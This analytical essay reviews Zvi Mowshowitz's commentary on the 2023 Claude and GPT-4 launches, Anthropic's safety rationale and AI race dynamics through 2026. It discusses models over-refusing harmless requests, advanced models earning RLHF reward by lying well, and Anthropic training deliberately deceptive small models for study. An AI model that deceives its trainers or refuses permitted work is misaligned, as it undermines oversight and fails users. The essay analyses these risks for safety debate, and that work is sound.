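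In AI #5, Mowshowitz had also raised the possibility of a "reverse effect", in which convincing evidence for conspiracy theories stops persuading people because anyone can produce it for any theory. Jordan Rhone, who used Midjourney to make pictures of a crew faking the 1969 moon landing, made a similar point to Vice, saying he hoped conspiracy theorists would lose interest if they were shown exactly what they had always wanted to see.

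Fake images also make real photographs less convincing. Ars Technica's *The AI slop drops right from the top* (September 2025) warned that fakes let bad actors dismiss recorded events as "fake news." A politician caught on camera only has to make it seem possible that the recording is fake. People can also make this mistake innocently, as Mowshowitz did in March 2023 when he took a real woman's photograph for a Midjourney picture.

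## Claude's release and the race between AI companies

In his few sentences on Claude in AI #4, Mowshowitz gave two reasons not to make too much of its apparent good behavior. People might not have tried very hard to break it yet, and Anthropic might have done better largely by making Claude "no fun".

A count of a model's harmful answers means little without a count of the harmless requests it refused, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Neither Mowshowitz nor Anthropic gave either number for Claude. OpenAI had tried to keep GPT-4 from refusing harmless requests. It had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, then checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse them. Mowshowitz liked the idea, but he joked that "default fun is down 82%" when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests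 for disallowed content.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) relied on reports from early customers that Claude was "much less likely to produce harmful outputs". Anthropic had picked these companies for a closed test, and they included Notion, Quora and a legal firm that used Claude to suggest friendlier wording for contracts. Such customers have little reason to attack a model, so their reports can't settle whether Claude would hold up against people who do. One user of Quora's app found Claude "more interactive and creative in its storytelling", which is weak evidence against the "no fun" criticism, since Anthropic was unlikely to publish complaints.

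Claude also got less scrutiny than it might have on another day. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* noted that GPT-4's announcement somewhat overshadowed Claude's.

### Anthropic's case for building powerful models

Mowshowitz wrote much more about Anthropic's reasons for building such models at all, which *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had set out six days before the release. He went through them in AI #4.

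Anthropic expected progress to be fast. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and more computing power had reliably produced better models. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer this progress to take centuries, but it had to prepare for what it expected.

Anthropic also argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives people, might appear only in models with near-human ability. Some safety methods don't work on weak models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, so it has to be good enough at criticism. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, it thought people would need large models to prove that.

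Anthropic admitted that a safety company faces a difficult trade-off. Building frontier models may speed up the technology it is worried about, but staying far behind may leave it studying the wrong systems.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how hard AI safety turns out to be. Anthropic described three scenarios:

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do | Mowshowitz's reaction |
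|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough | Speed up the benefits and reduce lesser harms | "Can't Happen" |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough work can prevent it | Identify the risks and spread safe training methods | He would call it the "super optimistic scenario" |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much smarter than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm | An excellent description |

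Mowshowitz put his expectations between intermediate and pessimistic. He thought solutions almost certainly existed but would be extremely hard to find, and even harder to find without falling behind. Everyone would then have to use them, or someone would have to stop the people who didn't.

### Methods that work until they matter

Anthropic's approach depends on AI problems showing up first in systems too weak to do much damage, so that they can be fixed before more powerful systems are built. Mowshowitz saw very good reasons to expect safety methods to work on existing models and then "inevitably fail at the exact transition" where nobody could recover from the failure.

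He illustrated the worry elsewhere in AI #4 with the example of RLHF, which rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. A weak model may earn most of its rewards by being helpful, but a sufficiently advanced one could earn the same rewards by lying well, and its trainers would see the same good results.

Anthropic partly agreed. It warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody built a very powerful system. One of its answers was to train weaker models to be deceptive and study them. This is useful if a small model trained to be deceptive resembles a large one that becomes deceptive by itself, which is hard to know in advance.

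A LessWrong commenter was far more optimistic and gave the intermediate scenario a probability of about 98%. The commenter cited research in which human preferences were built into a model's initial training, instead of being added afterward, and misalignment fell as researchers added data. Another commenter didn't see what this showed about a system whose reasoning people can't follow. That objection seems right, and 98% is a high probability to base on results like these.

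Mowshowitz liked several of Anthropic's research plans anyway. One was to reward a model for using methods people understand, rather than only for getting the right result. He wrote that he was "not confident this couldn't possibly work, which is high praise." He was warier of using AI systems to check other AI systems. He had his own ideas about this but kept them private because he thought they might mainly help people build more capable models.

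### Was Anthropic racing?

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for holding Claude back for almost a year. He expected the release to speed up AI development somewhat.

Mowshowitz's larger worry was that a company can use the speed of everyone else's progress as a reason to join in. Anthropic wrote that it was trying hard to avoid making the race worse, but he still worried about this a lot and thought Anthropic seemed to be racing anyway. Even so, he judged the plan overall to be "about as good as one could have hoped for" under the circumstances.

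Andy Matuschak was less generous in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the same document. He complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how its actions would affect other labs or discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Mowshowitz made a related point, that all the labs' safety plans depend on an organization being able to "hit the pause button", which he thought was harder than people realized.

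### OpenAI's forecasters

OpenAI had tried to estimate how launching GPT-4 would affect the race. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as different timing or publicity, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

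OpenAI launched GPT-4 anyway. It wrote that keeping publicity quiet doesn't help much when a product gives people new abilities they can easily use. Mowshowitz turned this into a short comic dialogue in which the forecasters suggest a quiet announcement and OpenAI answers that this doesn't work. They suggest a delay, or no release at all, and OpenAI says sorry, no. Mowshowitz did appreciate that OpenAI had asked the forecasters.

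The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch. The forecasters also predicted only that a delay would reduce acceleration, not that it would be worthwhile overall. But OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the effect and only a general reason for going ahead, that the launch balanced risks against useful applications and what it could learn, so it's hard to tell how large a benefit it rejected.

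The same part of the report quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and help it instead, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. The charter therefore gave OpenAI no reason to hold back in March 2023 just because Anthropic was releasing a chatbot.

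### Microsoft's ethics team and Google's timing

The evidence of pressure at Microsoft was more direct. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the company had eliminated its ethics and society team, whose memo about artists Mowshowitz also discussed. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting after the reorganization, in which the executive John Montgomery described "very very high" pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

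Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its general principles, and told Platformer that its overall investment in this work was increasing. Former members of the team said that product designers often didn't know how to apply those principles, and that the team's job had been to show them.

The layoffs did not upset Mowshowitz much. He thought the team's plans had nothing to do with preventing AI from killing everyone, and he joked that any company that hires a responsible AI team will eventually get a headline about firing it. Still, he was grateful to anyone who was saying "slow down", whatever their reasons, so the layoffs should probably have bothered him more than they did.

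Google's decision to announce its office tools on the day of GPT-4's launch is weaker evidence of racing. Mowshowitz half-jokingly suggested that Google wanted the general public to miss the news, which would be almost the opposite of racing. Google may also just have wanted to go before Microsoft. When Ben Parr wrote about Google's tools, he already knew that Microsoft had an AI event planned for that Thursday.

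Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described the same day as part of an "ultra-competitive launch cycle". It compared the launches to February, when Google and Microsoft had raced to hold rival events. Its post ends "Moloch, thy name is race dynamics." Moloch is a nickname, popular in Mowshowitz's circles, for competition that pushes everyone toward a result nobody wants. Only one paragraph of the post is about the race, and the rest is mostly an excited guide to what GPT-4 could do. Mowshowitz wrote far more about what racing might do to safety testing.

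Latent Space also reported that OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-4's technical details, citing competition as well as safety. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was becoming less open, because he thought its original plan to share its research was terrible. So competition may have slowed the spread of AI methods a little while speeding up product launches.

### Mowshowitz's own temptation

AI #4 begins with reasons to start an ambitious AI project. Even in a short window, a founder could make a lot of money and gain useful connections, reputation and expertise. The main reason not to start one was "if you think that's bad, actually". Mowshowitz did think it was bad, but he added, "I'm not not tempted." In AI #5, he called founding a company to advance AI capabilities "The Worst Thing You Could Do".

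Mowshowitz favored speed for nearly every technology other than AI, except research that makes viruses more dangerous and possibly social media. He wrote in AI #5 that people who call for regulation are wrong about almost everything else, so hearing their usual arguments used against AI gave him an instinctive urge to go full speed ahead. He also thought bad rules elsewhere were part of the problem, because if talented people can't easily build houses or cure diseases, more of them will work on AI.

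Mowshowitz expected AI rules to protect established companies from competitors, as rules often do. Normally he would have objected, but he wanted slower progress and less competition in AI, so he didn't much care if the established companies made more money.

Some of Mowshowitz's opponents thought that people like him who worried about doom already had the advantage. One of them, who posts as Beff Jezos, claimed that they controlled the minds of executives at the big AI companies. Mowshowitz replied that he would love this to be true, but the heads of Microsoft and Google were putting AI into every product as fast as they could, and OpenAI was cutting its prices by 90%.

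AI #5 also covers an argument by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI risk. Todd thought the AI safety movement, which Mowshowitz supports, had plausibly sped up AI by several years. But Todd argued that without the movement, AI would have arrived a few years later with nobody paying attention to safety. Mowshowitz found this plausible. The argument also fairly describes the tradeoff Anthropic was making.

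### Can people decline to build something profitable?

Mowshowitz believed that they could, and that history supported him. AI #4 links to a list of technologies that people had restricted or left alone. A LessWrong commenter went through the list and called his claim "obviously and thoroughly false". The commenter argued that nobody had a business case for geoengineering yet, that editing the genes of future children was very risky for little gain, and that the alternatives to CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were not much worse or more expensive. The commenter added that powerful countries did use nuclear power, fracking and advanced weapons, and that a country that banned AI development would be giving up its future independence.

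The commenter is right that people lost little by giving up many of these technologies. But nuclear power is expensive partly because of regulation, so its cost doesn't show that regulation is powerless. AI looks harder to give up than CFCs, since it has no cheap substitute. Mowshowitz's own argument about office software suggests a further difficulty, because a company that expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason not to wait.

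### Did one release cause another?

The timeline of March 2023 is good evidence that releases were coming fast, but much weaker evidence that one release caused another. OpenAI had the core GPT-4 model by August 2022, and Anthropic had Claude even earlier, so neither company built its model in response to the other's launch. ChatGPT's plug-ins came nine days after GPT-4, but OpenAI must have been working on them for longer.

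Montgomery's remarks show that Microsoft's leaders wanted to move quickly. But the race had begun before the March launches made it so visible. Montgomery made the remarks months earlier, apparently before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

Anthropic's own account is the best evidence that one company's releases affected another's. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller, which means it released Claude partly because other companies' public models had caught up. Presumably Claude had been ahead in 2022, and releasing it then would have shown competitors what was possible. Anthropic published this explanation before GPT-4 came out, so the release that influenced its decision was probably ChatGPT.

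If every company waited for the others in this way, none would go first. But once one does, the rule lets the rest follow quickly.

Mowshowitz's prediction that Claude's release would speed things up is harder to check. Most people overlooked the release, so it probably didn't make Google or OpenAI hurry much in March 2023. Anthropic's later models are more likely to have done so.

### The race in late 2026

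By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level at the frontier, so Anthropic no longer waited for competitors to catch up before releasing a model. It had also changed its promises. In 2023, it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes.

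In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which it said would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that, with so much competition, blindly following this principle wouldn't make the world safer. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

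This supports his 2023 worry much better than the launch dates do, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. That argument may be correct. If other companies would build equally dangerous models anyway, one company's pause might achieve little, so an agreement between companies would be more valuable.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to start on one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With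 natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2.1 is as unsure as someone choosing among 2.1 equally likely options.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross the first until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a specific milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". In 2023, OpenAI had turned down a delay that its own forecasters expected to help.

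In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026) soon published the company's own loss curve, on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work on shared measures. But he noted that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief cites his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on a capability index. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only loss, they would do more reinforcement learning instead,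 which might be more dangerous.

Compliance with the limit would also be hard to check, because each company measures loss on its own private code and outsiders can't compare the numbers directly. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay proposes outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without some such check, a company could always suspect its competitors of ignoring the limit, and would then have the same reason to ignore it that Anthropic gave in February.
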